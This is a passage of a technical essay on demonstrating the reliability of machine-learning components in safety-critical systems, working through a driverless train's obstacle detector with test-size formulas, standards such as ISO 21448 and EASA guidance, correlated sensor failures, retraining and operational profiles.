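Ashmore thinks the large volume of safety-critical software in use shows that rigorous processes are effective, although it does not show how reliable any particular program is. Trained networks have no comparable service record in such critical roles, and may not get one soon. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a flight school, as saying that EASA does not expect, before 2035, to approve systems that decide and act automatically.

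The argument from careful development is therefore much weaker for a trained model. This matters less for the detector, because the railway can measure a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 with a few thousand suitable obstacles. Ashmore doubts that standards will ever demand such measurements, since they are impractical for some software, and he says that millions of hours of testing stretches "the bounds of plausibility". The harder case is a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, where no one can test for long enough and the argument from careful development does not hold either. At that level, engineers can give the network a less critical job or surround it with other equipment.

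### How the newer standards handle learned components

Road-vehicle standards have moved towards measurement. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, for example because a camera system recognises pedestrians poorly in the rain. According to Burton, it requires developers to define quantitative *acceptance criteria* for each safety goal and *validation targets*, the values the evidence must reach to support the claim that the system meets those criteria. Developers can then refine both and allocate them to parts of the system, such as perception.

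For the railway, an acceptance criterion would be no more than one harmful collision in 800 train-years. A validation target would be a test on randomly chosen obstacles that supports a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Burton writes the condition for the learned part as

P(G | A) ≥ AC,

where A is a set of assumptions about the conditions, G is what the component must then guarantee, and AC is the lowest acceptable probability that it does. In the detector's case, A could be "there is an obstacle on this line and no dense fog", G could be "the detector reports it at least 600 metres ahead", and AC would be 0.999. If the harm is greater, AC rises, perhaps to 0.9999.

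Burton points out that a lower target failure rate needs a more exact estimate, so a higher AC also requires better measurement. Labelling errors that hardly affect a test against a limit of 1 in 100 can decide the result of a test against 1 in 10,000.

Burton's guarantees can also restrict how errors are distributed, by limiting consecutive misses or requiring similar error rates for different kinds of object. He cautions that nobody can fully characterise the inputs a complex system will encounter, so a measured failure rate is only an approximation and usually needs support from other kinds of evidence.

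According to Salako and Muhammad, ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components and gives guidance on building the safety argument. A learned component in a car therefore has to meet two kinds of requirement that get stricter as criticality rises. The ASIL determines how rigorous and independent the development and checking must be, and the acceptance criteria determine how well it must perform.

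In aviation, EASA's concept paper keeps the traditional order of work. Engineers classify the hazards, set safety objectives in proportion to them, allocate an assurance level, and then define performance metrics for the learned component. A system that uses machine learning should pose no more risk than an equivalent traditional system. The requirements also depend on the system's authority. At Level 1 it only assists a person, at Level 2 it can decide and act while a person supervises, and at Level 3 a person has little or no chance to intervene. In an aircraft, something like the driverless train's detector would be at Level 3. Pai complains that EASA's guidance does not explain how to get from a safety objective to a valid performance requirement for a model, a step that his own method supplies.

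These documents were still unfinished in the autumn of 2026. Issue 02 of the concept paper covers Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 EASA published a proposed Issue 03, open for comment until 12 August, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). EASA had proposed its first rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system can be and bars safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service.

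The draft ARP6983 / ED-324, from the aerospace standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, sets an explicit limit of this kind. Its first issue covers only models that learn offline from labelled examples, and only components at DAL C or below. This normally excludes components whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. For components within scope, the safety effect determines which objectives developers have to meet. The two organisations planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still listed it as a draft in October, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

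Their presentation describes a deployed model as either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", as aviation does for ordinary software. It also equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of errors. Those statements are hard to reconcile unless a "correct" model is one that makes no more errors than its threshold allows, which is the only sense in which the obstacle detector could qualify.

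The cap at DAL C seems sensible, because little of the argument from careful development holds for a network. The cap also leaves the draft with no method for the most critical functions. Designers who want to use machine learning in those functions will need an architecture in which safety depends mostly on other equipment.

### Adding a second sensor

The train's designers could add a radar and let the train brake when either sensor reports an obstacle. A dangerous miss then requires both to fail. If the radar misses 1 obstacle in 50 and its misses are independent of the camera's, the camera's miss probability p has to satisfy

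p × 0.02 ≤ 0.001, so p ≤ 0.05.

The camera is now allowed to miss 50 obstacles in 1,000 instead of 1. A vision model that misses 30 in 1,000 would exceed the limit on its own, but the combined miss rate would be 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006, which is within the limit. False alarms will be more common, because either sensor can now stop the train when the track is clear.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. In the next table, the camera still misses 3% of obstacles overall and the radar 2%, but both miss more in heavy rain at dusk.

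| Conditions | Share of obstacles | Camera misses | Radar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain at dusk | 5% | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| All other conditions | 95% | 1.05% | 1.05% | 0.011% |
| Overall | 100% | 3% | 2% | 0.41% |

The pair misses 4.1 obstacles in 1,000, almost seven times as many as the simple multiplication predicts and four times the limit. The sensors have no common part in this example. Even in the rain, a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely, since 40% of 20% is 8%. The shared failures arise only because the same weather is difficult for both. In general,

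P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average miss probabilities, θ₁ and θ₂ are the probabilities for a particular obstacle in particular conditions, and the covariance measures how far the sensors find the same cases difficult. If the radar stays as it is, the developers would have to reduce the camera's misses in all conditions to about a quarter, or 7 in 1,000 overall. That is still easier than 1 in 1,000, but much of the gain has gone.

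Some obstacles, such as a dark wooden beam lying flat between the rails, may be invisible to both sensors. If 1 in 2,000 obstacles is of this kind, these obstacles use up half the allowance, and the camera's limit falls from 50 in 1,000 to about 25, even if all other misses are independent. If 1 in 1,000 is, they use up the whole allowance, and making the camera better at detecting other obstacles cannot bring the pair within it.

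Equipment can also fail together. The sensors may share a power supply, a computer, a dirty window or a mistake in the requirements, such as the half-metre rule that misses a person lying on the track. Aviation engineers look for such causes with a *common mode analysis*, which EASA describes as the usual way to deal with development errors that could affect several parts at once. For two learned components, the analysis should include the training images and the people who labelled them. ISO 26262 allows designers to split a strict requirement between two less strict components if they can show that the components are sufficiently independent.

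The railway has to test the two sensors together, presenting the same obstacles to both at the same time and counting the ones that both miss. Separate tests would take far fewer obstacles, because the limits are 1 in 20 for the camera and 1 in 50 for the radar instead of 1 in 1,000. But multiplying their results assumes that the sensors fail independently, which separate tests cannot show. The limit for joint misses is still 1 in 1,000, so testing the pair directly takes as many obstacles as testing the original camera. The railway could use fewer by concentrating on rain at dusk and other conditions in which both sensors are more likely to miss obstacles, as long as it knows how often each condition occurs on the line.

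## How many tests are needed to show a failure rate

The railway needs evidence that the train misses at most 1 obstacle in 1,000, whether it tests the camera alone or the camera and radar together. The simplest test is to present a run of obstacles and require that the detector miss none. A bad detector can pass a short run by luck, so the run has to be long enough to make that unlikely.

### The zero-failure formula

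Suppose a detector misses each obstacle with probability p, whatever happened with the obstacles before it. It detects one obstacle with probability 1 − p, two in a row with probability (1 − p)², and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At confidence level C, a detector exactly at the limit may get through the run with a probability of at most 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

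n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For the railway, p = 0.001 and C = 0.95, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2.

The railway needs 2,995 obstacles without a miss. A detector worse than the limit is even less likely to get through.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence, n is about 4.6/p. A thousand tests are too few to show a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, because a detector with exactly that rate would get through 1,000 obstacles without a miss 37% of the time, and one with twice that rate would do so 14% of the time.

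Ladkin and Littlewood apply the rule to the reliability levels of IEC 61508. The years in the table are for a single system running without a break.

| Failure probability or rate to be shown | Failure-free record for 95% confidence | Failure-free record for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ per demand | 30 demands | 46 demands |
| 10⁻² per demand | 300 demands | 460 demands |
| 10⁻³ per demand | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
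| 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 460,000 hours (52 years) |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million hours (340 years) | 4.6 million hours (520 years) |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 46 million hours (5,200 years) |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million hours (34,000 years) | 460 million hours (52,000 years) |

Engineers have run tests about as large as those in the per-demand rows of the table. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports a test with about 46,000 demands on the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

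Ladkin and Littlewood attach conditions to these numbers. The failure probability must stay constant, the outcome of one demand must not depend on earlier ones, and the testers must notice every failure. If the testers overlook one in five of the detector's misses, a detector at the limit of 1 miss in 1,000 obstacles will appear to miss only 0.8 in 1,000, and the railway will need 3,744 obstacles with no recorded miss instead of 2,995.

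### Rejecting a good detector

An acceptance test can wrongly pass a detector that is worse than the limit or wrongly reject one that is good enough. The railway has capped the chance of the first error at 5%, but the zero-failure formula does not cap the chance of the second.

A failed test is weak evidence that a detector is bad, because detectors that exceed the railway's requirement often fail too. A detector that misses 1 obstacle in 2,000 is twice as good as required, but it detects all 2,995 obstacles in the test with probability 0.9995²⁹⁹⁵ = 0.22, so it fails 78% of the time. A detector ten times as good as required still fails about 26% of the time. To pass with 95% probability, a detector can miss no more than about 1 obstacle in 58,000.

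The railway can allow a miss and test for longer. The detector then passes with no misses or with exactly one, and the condition becomes

(1 − p)ⁿ + n p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

which gives n = 4,742 for the railway's limit. Two permitted misses take about 6,300 obstacles.

The railway has to choose one of these plans before it starts. Suppose it plans for no misses, sees one at obstacle 2,000, and then extends the test to 4,742 obstacles with one miss allowed. A detector exactly at the limit can now pass either the original test or the extended one, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

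If the railway also wants a fair chance of passing a good detector, it has to say how good. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a system that developers expect to fail half as often as the limit allows:

n ≥ (z_a √(p₁(1 − p₁)) + z_b √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p₁)².

Here p₀ is the limit, p₁ is the failure probability of the good system, and z_a and z_b are the normal-distribution values for the accepted risks of rejecting the good system and of accepting a system at the limit. With p₀ = 0.001, p₁ = 0.0005, a 20% risk of rejection (z_a = 0.84) and a 5% risk of wrong acceptance (z_b = 1.645), the test needs about 20,000 obstacles. An exact calculation gives about 19,440 obstacles with up to 12 misses allowed.

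| True miss rate | Chance of passing: 2,995 obstacles, no misses | Chance of passing: 4,742 obstacles, at most 1 miss | Chance of passing: 19,440 obstacles, at most 12 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 31% | 82% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 55% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 92% | over 99.9% |

All three plans protect passengers equally well against a detector whose failure rate is at the limit. The longer plans mainly protect the maker from having a good detector fail the test, so it would be reasonable for the maker to pay for the extra obstacles. But the railway benefits too, because a maker whose good detector keeps failing will press for another attempt or a looser scoring rule.

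### Other objectives need other numbers

If the railway wants to know the miss rate itself, the number of tests depends on how precise the estimate has to be. Wiesbrock's formula is n ≥ (z/d)² p, where n is the number of tests, p is the miss rate, d is the acceptable error in either direction, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a detector that misses about 1 obstacle in 1,000, estimating the rate to within 0.5 in 1,000 requires testing on about 15,400 obstacles, and estimating it to within 0.2 in 1,000 requires about 96,000.

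Comparing two detectors is also expensive. Suppose one misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and the other 2 in 1,000. The railway wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (statisticians call this *power*) and accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference in either direction when there is none. If it tests each detector on its own set of obstacles, the number per detector is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 23,500,

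where p₁ and p₂ are now the two miss rates. At that size the better detector would miss about 24 obstacles and the other about 47. With fewer tests, the two counts are so small that chance could easily explain the gap.

The railway can get by with far fewer obstacles if it shows both detectors the same ones. If the worse detector misses every obstacle that the better one misses, about 8,000 shared obstacles are enough. If the two detectors' misses are independent, the railway still needs about 23,500, although it can use each one to test both detectors.

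The maker's 10,000 tests would be too few to distinguish a detector whose failure rate is at the limit from one that fails twice as often, if each detector faces a different set of obstacles. They would be far too few to estimate a failure rate precisely.

### A separate claim for each condition

A detector can average 1 miss in 1,000 obstacles and still work badly in snow. The railway might therefore divide the operational design domain into twelve conditions: clear weather, rain, snow and light mist, each by day, at dusk and at night. Showing that the detector meets the limit in each condition separately takes 12 × 2,995 = 35,940 obstacles.

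The meaning of the 5% risk then depends on how the railway uses the results. If the train may run only when the detector has passed in all twelve conditions, a detector that falls short of the requirement in even one condition still has at most a 5% chance of approval. But nearly every good detector would fail too. One that is twice as good as required in every condition would pass all twelve tests about once in 64 million attempts, and one that is ten times as good would pass less than 3% of the time.

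The railway could instead approve each condition as the detector passes it, so that, for example, the train runs in rain by day but stays in the depot on snowy nights. If the detector is exactly at the limit in every condition, it has a 5% chance of passing each test and a 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% chance of passing at least one of the twelve. To keep that overall chance below 5%, the railway can divide the 5% equally among the twelve tests. Each condition then needs 5,478 obstacles, for a total of 65,736.

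A plan that needs fewer tests combines the overall limit with a looser one for each condition. The railway could ask for 1 in 1,000 on average and no worse than 1 in 100 in any condition. The looser limit requires 299 obstacles per condition with no misses, or 3,588 for all twelve, and some of the 2,995 random obstacles from the main test will count towards it. This would expose a detector that misses 1 obstacle in 20 in snow but not one that misses 1 in 200, so the railway has to decide whether it can accept that miss rate on snowy days.

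Making a separate claim for each operating condition can quickly use up the available data. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested networks that detect cars with lidar. Their target limited the share of wrong detections among those the software accepted, and they asked whether a setting that met the target in one condition would also meet it in another, such as rain instead of clear weather, or far instead of near distance. They used two widely used public collections of driving data, KITTI and nuScenes, and applied the zero-failure formula to calculate how much data such a claim would need. When they counted each continuous recording as one test, because neighbouring frames are not independent, neither collection was large enough to show that the networks met any of the limits they considered. Patel and Jung conclude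 that meeting a target in one condition is evidence for another only after testing in that other condition.

### Retraining starts the count again

Suppose the detector misses the 2,500th obstacle, and the maker retrains it with more pictures of that kind of obstacle. The maker would like to count the 2,499 obstacles that the old version detected toward the new version's test.

For ordinary programs, Littlewood's conservative approach is to treat a repaired program as new and count only the failure-free tests since the last change. An assessor can't infer the effect of the last repair from the program's earlier history, and a bad repair could make the program worse by any amount. This approach seems even more appropriate for a network, because retraining produces a different model. Salako and Muhammad cite research on carrying evidence over from an old version to a new one, but that research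 relies on further assumptions about how the two versions are related.

If the detector misses 1 obstacle in 2,000 and retraining never changes that rate, a maker that restarts the test after every miss will need about 6,900 obstacles on average to get 2,995 in a row without a miss.

Restarting the test also weakens the evidence. A detector exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each full test. If the maker may retrain and retest without limit, and retraining doesn't change the failure rate, some version is more likely than not to pass within fourteen attempts. The railway would then receive a report of 2,995 obstacles without a miss and might never learn of the earlier failed tests.

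One remedy is to make each new test longer. The railway can allow a 2.5% risk for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, 0.625% for the third, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. The tests then need 3,688, 4,380 and 5,073 obstacles without a failure. This only works if the maker reports every attempt and each test uses fresh obstacles, since a network may have learned the old ones in training.

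### Butler and Finelli's argument

Testing can show that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but the limits in the per-hour rows of Ladkin and Littlewood's table would take decades or millennia of testing. In their classic 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible amount of testing can establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, and that the proposed alternatives end up requiring the same testing.

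Life-critical systems have traditionally had to keep their failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for missions of 1 to 10 hours. Butler and Finelli call a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour *ultrareliability*.

Next, they treat software failures as a matter of chance, because nobody can predict when an input that the program gets wrong will arrive. If the program receives K inputs an hour and gets each wrong with a constant probability p, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

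P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ ≈ 1 − e⁻ᴷᵖᵗ.

This is the formula for a component with a constant failure rate. If a flight-control program handles 10 inputs a second, p must be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the probability of failure in a 10-hour flight to be 10⁻⁹.

The direct way to measure such a rate is to run copies of the system under real conditions until some of them fail. If n copies run at once, testers replace any that fail, and μ is the mean time to failure of one copy, the expected time until r failures is μ r / n. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in 10 hours corresponds to a μ of about 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for a single failure then takes this long:

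| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion hours (about 1.14 million years) |
| 10 | 1 billion hours (about 114,000 years) |
| 100 | 100 million hours (about 11,400 years) |
| 10,000 | 1 million hours (114 years) |

These figures are correct, but they are average waiting times for a failure in a system that exactly meets the requirement. A 95% bound takes three times as long, which with 10,000 copies means about 342 years without a failure. Butler and Finelli warn that one failure is too few for a good test. A one-failure test set to reject a system that exactly meets the requirement only 5% of the time will accept a system ten times worse 60% of the time.

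Engineers can try to reduce the testing needed by using a *reliability growth model*, which fits a curve to the failure rates of successive versions of a program during debugging and extrapolates it to the latest one. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data for a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued perfectly, engineers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

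Littlewood explains that debugging slows down because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Later faults are harder to find, and fixing them improves the program less. Between the 40th and 130th failures of one command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A study of IBM systems found that about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of operation.

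Another way to reduce the testing needed is to have separate teams write three programs and use the majority output, so that the system fails only when at least two programs are wrong on the same input. If each program fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, the probability of a joint failure is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per input, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one input a second. Testers could check each program's one-in-a-million rate fairly easily, then calculate the system's rate. However, if the failures are not independent, the probability of a joint failure could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than would be expected if their failures were independent.

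Butler and Finelli then ask whether a better experiment could show that programs fail independently, and conclude that it could not at this level of reliability. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours, which is hundreds of times more often than independence implies. A test lasting 100 years would have only an 8% chance of revealing a joint failure. The testers would probably conclude that the programs were independent and overestimate the system's reliability. To know the rate of joint failures, they would have to measure it directly, which is the original problem.

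Butler and Finelli see two unappealing choices: relax the requirement to a level that engineers can test, or give up experimental proof.

Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different route, which Littlewood summarises in his 2000 paper. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, an observer can claim only a 50:50 chance that it will run for another t₀ hours without failing. One way to derive this is to assume that every failure rate was equally plausible before the test. The probability of surviving a further t hours is then

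P = t₀ / (t₀ + t),

which is ½ when t = t₀. For the chance of failure in a 10-hour flight to be 10⁻⁹, t₀ has to be about 10¹⁰ hours, the figure at the top of Butler and Finelli's table. Someone with good reason to expect low failure rates from the start could claim more, but the claim would then rest largely on those reasons.

Both arguments are about the reliability anyone can demonstrate before a system enters service. Littlewood stresses that this is different from the reliability engineers can achieve, and some systems have been very reliable in operation. Neither argument depends on how programmers write code, so both apply unchanged to a trained network.

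### Testing slow systems fast

Butler and Finelli discuss one exception themselves. If a system receives few inputs in service but testers can run each one quickly, the testing time falls to

D = R K t / P,

where R is the time to test one input, K is the number of inputs per unit of operating time, t is the length of the mission and P is the permitted failure probability. With R at a tenth of a second and P at 10⁻⁹ for 10 hours, the expected wait for a failure is 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second. It is about 32 years at one input an hour and 16 days at one a month.

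They doubt this helps much in practice. Nobody can slow down a flight-control system to make it easier to test, slow systems usually need more computing time for each input, and checking the answer can take longer than running the program.

The exception is much more useful for the train, because its detector rarely has to act. The 20 trains together meet 40 dangerous obstacles a year, so the railway would wait about 75 years for 2,995 of them. If it has 30-second recordings of 2,995 separate approaches, one computer can play them all to the detector in about 25 hours. If staff have to place real objects on a closed track and manage 12 approaches a day, the test takes about 250 days, which is also feasible.

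Faster computers have also weakened part of the 1993 argument by making tests faster, but testing learned perception still requires suitable inputs. A system with ten inputs a second would process about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ inputs before its expected first failure. Ten thousand processors that each handled 100 pictures a second could process that many in about 11 years, and a larger data centre would take less time. But nobody has 3.6 × 10¹⁴ different, realistic pictures with correct answers. Even for more modest targets, Wiesbrock says that obtaining enough labelled test data is very time-consuming, and recommends generating test cases by simulation.

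### Running many copies at once

Butler and Finelli's table includes parallel testing, but even 10,000 copies tested at once would take 114 years. They add that hardware costs rarely allow more than 10 copies. Copies of a neural network are almost free by comparison, and some learned systems run in very large fleets. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day accumulate 365 million hours a year. If they all ran the same software and nobody saw a failure, about ten months of driving would support a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁸ per hour at 95% confidence.

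Testing on a fleet has two difficulties. Identical copies of a network respond identically, so 10,000 copies that watch the same recording amount to one test. A fleet of that size also usually exists only after the maker has put the system into service, when passengers already bear the risk. Running the software without letting it control anything avoids that risk, but an update to the network still restarts the count under Littlewood's conservative rule.

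Parallel testing helps the railway very little because 20 trains are too few. A thousand trains would meet 2,995 dangerous obstacles in about 18 months.

### Choosing a less extreme target

The strongest objection is that many functions do not need ultrareliability. Butler and Finelli argue only about failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour and accept that experiments can work for higher rates. Pai derived a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation for the aircraft system that detects No Entry signs. By the zero-failure formula, about 15,000 taxi operations without a missed sign would support this limit at 95% confidence. That is a large test, but an aircraft maker could run it. The network's own limit, a miss probability of 0.1 per picture, would take only 29 pictures without a miss, but that result would not support the limit per operation.

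Giving each component a moderate target can also replace the problem of running enough tests with the problem of showing that the components fail independently. In the railway's two-sensor design, the camera would have to detect 59 obstacles without a miss to meet its limit of 1 in 20, and the radar 149 to meet its limit of 1 in 50. That is 208 tests in total, instead of 2,995 for testing the sensors together. But the separate tests rely on independence, an assumption that Butler and Finelli reject for separately written programs. The railway can avoid this assumption by testing the sensors together against the joint limit of 1 in 1,000, but it could not do so for a joint limit of one in a billion.

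*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) evaluates a design for slow driverless freight trains that combines three modules, each with two detection channels. Assuming the modules are independent, it calculates a hazard rate that is acceptable for some applications. The result is useful for choosing a design, but anyone who relies on it has to justify both the independence assumption and the miss rate of each channel.

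Data can also be scarce for a single component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that a perception component may occasionally miss an object, and that accurately estimating the failure rate of a reliable component takes large amounts of data. It recommends stating the uncertainty of the estimate. If the railway has tested only 1,000 obstacles and missed none, for instance, it can claim a miss rate of at most 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, and then decide whether a speed limit or an attendant would make that rate acceptable.

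Littlewood describes a design that reaches a stricter figure without assuming that two systems fail independently. A complex main system has a simple backup, and engineers estimate the probability that the backup contains no design faults at all. If the main system fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect, then

P(both fail) ≤ 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶.

This still assumes that failures of the main system are unrelated to whether the backup is imperfect, which Littlewood finds more plausible than assuming that the two systems fail independently. Testers can support the 10⁻⁴ figure with 30,000 failure-free demands, but the 1% figure has to come from mathematical proof or a very thorough analysis of the backup. A learned detector could be the main system in such a design but not the backup, because nobody expects a trained network to be perfect.

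## Which test cases count: representative and independent samples

The formula that gives 2,995 obstacles for the railway assumes that testers draw obstacles with the same probabilities as they occur on the line, and that a miss on one obstacle doesn't make a miss on another more likely. Real test collections often break both assumptions. If the mix of obstacles is wrong, the measured miss rate can differ from the true rate on the line. Near-copies of the same obstacle also provide less evidence than an equal number of independent tests.

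### The operational profile

An *operational profile* states how often each kind of input occurs in real use. For the detector, it would give the shares of deer, people, branches and trolleys among the obstacles on the line, and how those shares vary with light and weather. If qᵢ is the share of kind i, and pᵢ is the probability that the detector misses an obstacle of that kind, then

P(miss) = Σᵢ qᵢ pᵢ.

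Training determines the pᵢ, but the qᵢ depend on where the system is used. Wiesbrock's two testers reported 94% and 86% for the same program because they chose different mixes of cats and dogs. The program scores 90.7% on the German mix.

Both testers can correct their figures by weighting, but they lose precision. The tester with 900 cats has only 100 dogs, and those 100 determine three sevenths of the corrected result. That result is about as precise as one from 335 photographs drawn at random, although the tester used 1,000. Weighting can't correct for a kind of animal missing from the photographs.

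### How closely the test has to match

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in a test record must have exactly the same distribution as the inputs in future use. Their example is software with a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on so that a technician can look at internal data. In this mode, the software stops doing its critical job. The maintainer's operating records leave these sessions out, which is reasonable, since nobody was relying on the software at the time. If a new customer's inputs match the records except that they occasionally include that combination, the software will fail regularly, and the customer could not have predicted this from the records.

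The train could have the same problem. Suppose technicians calibrate the camera by holding up a chequered board, and the detector stops reporting obstacles whenever a chequered pattern is in view. None of the test obstacles has a chequered pattern, but 1 in 400 dangerous obstacles on the line is a barrier or vehicle with chequered tape. The detector could pass every test and still miss 2.5 dangerous obstacles in 1,000.

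There is a limit to how much damage a mismatch can do. If tᵢ is the share of kind i in the test, and the detector misses each kind equally often in both places, then

|P(miss on the line) − P(miss in the test)| ≤ ½ Σᵢ |qᵢ − tᵢ|.

In the chequered-tape example, the right-hand side is 1/400. That hardly matters for a target of 1 in 10, but it is too large for a target of 1 in 1,000 unless the railway has other evidence of how the detector handles the missing obstacles. A stricter target therefore needs a more accurate profile as well as more tests.

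Ladkin and Littlewood reach a stronger conclusion in another example, where a client wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function because it has run for about 100 million hours without failing. Everything the system receives between start-up and shut-down counts as one long input, which will hardly ever recur. They conclude that the future use would have to contain exactly the recorded inputs, and they cannot see how anyone could show that.

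This seems stricter than the mathematics requires. The test inputs and the future inputs have to come from the same distribution, but they don't have to be the same inputs. A pollster can learn about a country from 1,000 randomly chosen people without needing to meet them again. Similarly, recordings that the railway picks at random from its own line represent that line even though no two approaches are identical. Scepticism about the client is justified because its hours came from earlier uses of the operating system and weren't drawn at random from the planned use.

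The profile also has to cover conditions the designers believe are irrelevant. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

### Building a profile for a railway

Wiesbrock's main example is a driverless train. The railway meets only 40 dangerous obstacles a year, so it cannot draw thousands of them at random from its records. His method instead builds a profile from facts that are easier to find.

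1. **Describe the domain.** The tester lists what can occur on and around the track, with a few classes for each property. Rainfall might be none, rain, heavy rain or snow, and a line might be urban, regional, freight or high-speed. Every situation then falls into exactly one combination of classes, which serves as an abstract test case.
2. **Find out how often each class occurs by itself.** Weather tables give the frequency of fog, and railway institutes know the mix of lines. Some properties follow a known curve. German wind speeds, for instance, follow a Weibull distribution, so the tester can use a formula instead of a table.
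3. **State how the properties depend on each other.** It does not snow in warm weather, afternoons are warmer than nights, and high-speed lines have gentle curves. The tester writes each dependency as a rule or a rough curve and can add some random variation.
4. **Calculate the joint probabilities.** An algorithm keeps the frequencies from step 2 and fits the dependencies as closely as those frequencies allow.
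5. **Draw test cases at random from these probabilities.** The computer then fills in exact values. If "fast" means 50 to 150 km/h, it might pick 87 km/h. A simulator can turn the result into pictures.
6. **Set the stopping rule.** The sample-size formulas give the number of cases from the required failure rate and the accepted risks of error.

As an example of step 4, suppose 40% of days are cold and it snows on 10%. Multiplying the frequencies would make 6% of the test cases warm days with snow. The algorithm keeps both frequencies but assigns all the snow to cold days, which leaves 30% of days cold without snow and 60% warm without snow.

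*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) illustrates the stopping rule with a developer who claims a failure rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point. The rule requires at least 9,326 tests with no more than 513 failures. That limit is 5.5% of the tests, so a system with a true failure rate of 5.5% would pass about half the time. A customer who wants firm protection against such a system should allow fewer failures.

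The method relies on what Wiesbrock calls the *uniformity hypothesis*, that all cases within one combination of classes have the same probability of failure. If "rain at dusk" includes both dull ballast and rails that glare in the headlights, the hypothesis is probably false, and the result depends on which the computer happens to draw. Wiesbrock admits that testers can hardly ever refine the classes far enough, and advises them to make the model as fine as they can. The method also needs a complete list of what can occur, realistic pictures, and statistics that fit the particular railway line, since a national figure for fog could be badly wrong for a line that follows a river.

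The evidence for the method is encouraging but thin. Wiesbrock and Großmann tried it on a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians and had an accuracy of about 95.5% according to its developer. A test set that gave all combinations equal weight produced a clearly different figure. Sets that matched the frequency of each attribute came closer to the developer's figure, and a set that also modelled the dependencies came closer still. It made little difference whether the frequencies came from the data set or from public statistics and the experimenters' own estimates, which is useful because testers often have only statistics and estimates. But they drew every test set from the training data and used the developer's figure as their reference, so they showed only that the method can reproduce a known figure, which is easier than predicting how a network will perform on a street. In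 September 2026, Wiesbrock still described a thorough trial on a concrete AI system as the next step.

### Keeping a record for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method that estimates performance separately for each situation, such as rain at night. If a detector has succeeded r times and failed s times in a situation, their estimate of its success probability there is

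E = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The added numbers represent an initial guess of 50%, which matters only while there is little data. The uncertainty is 2 / (r + s + 2), which falls from 1 towards 0 as results accumulate. The method then combines the situations, weighting each by how often it occurs. If the tester is unsure whether a picture shows rain, the method splits the result between the possible situations, for example by counting 0.8 of a failure towards one and 0.2 towards the other.

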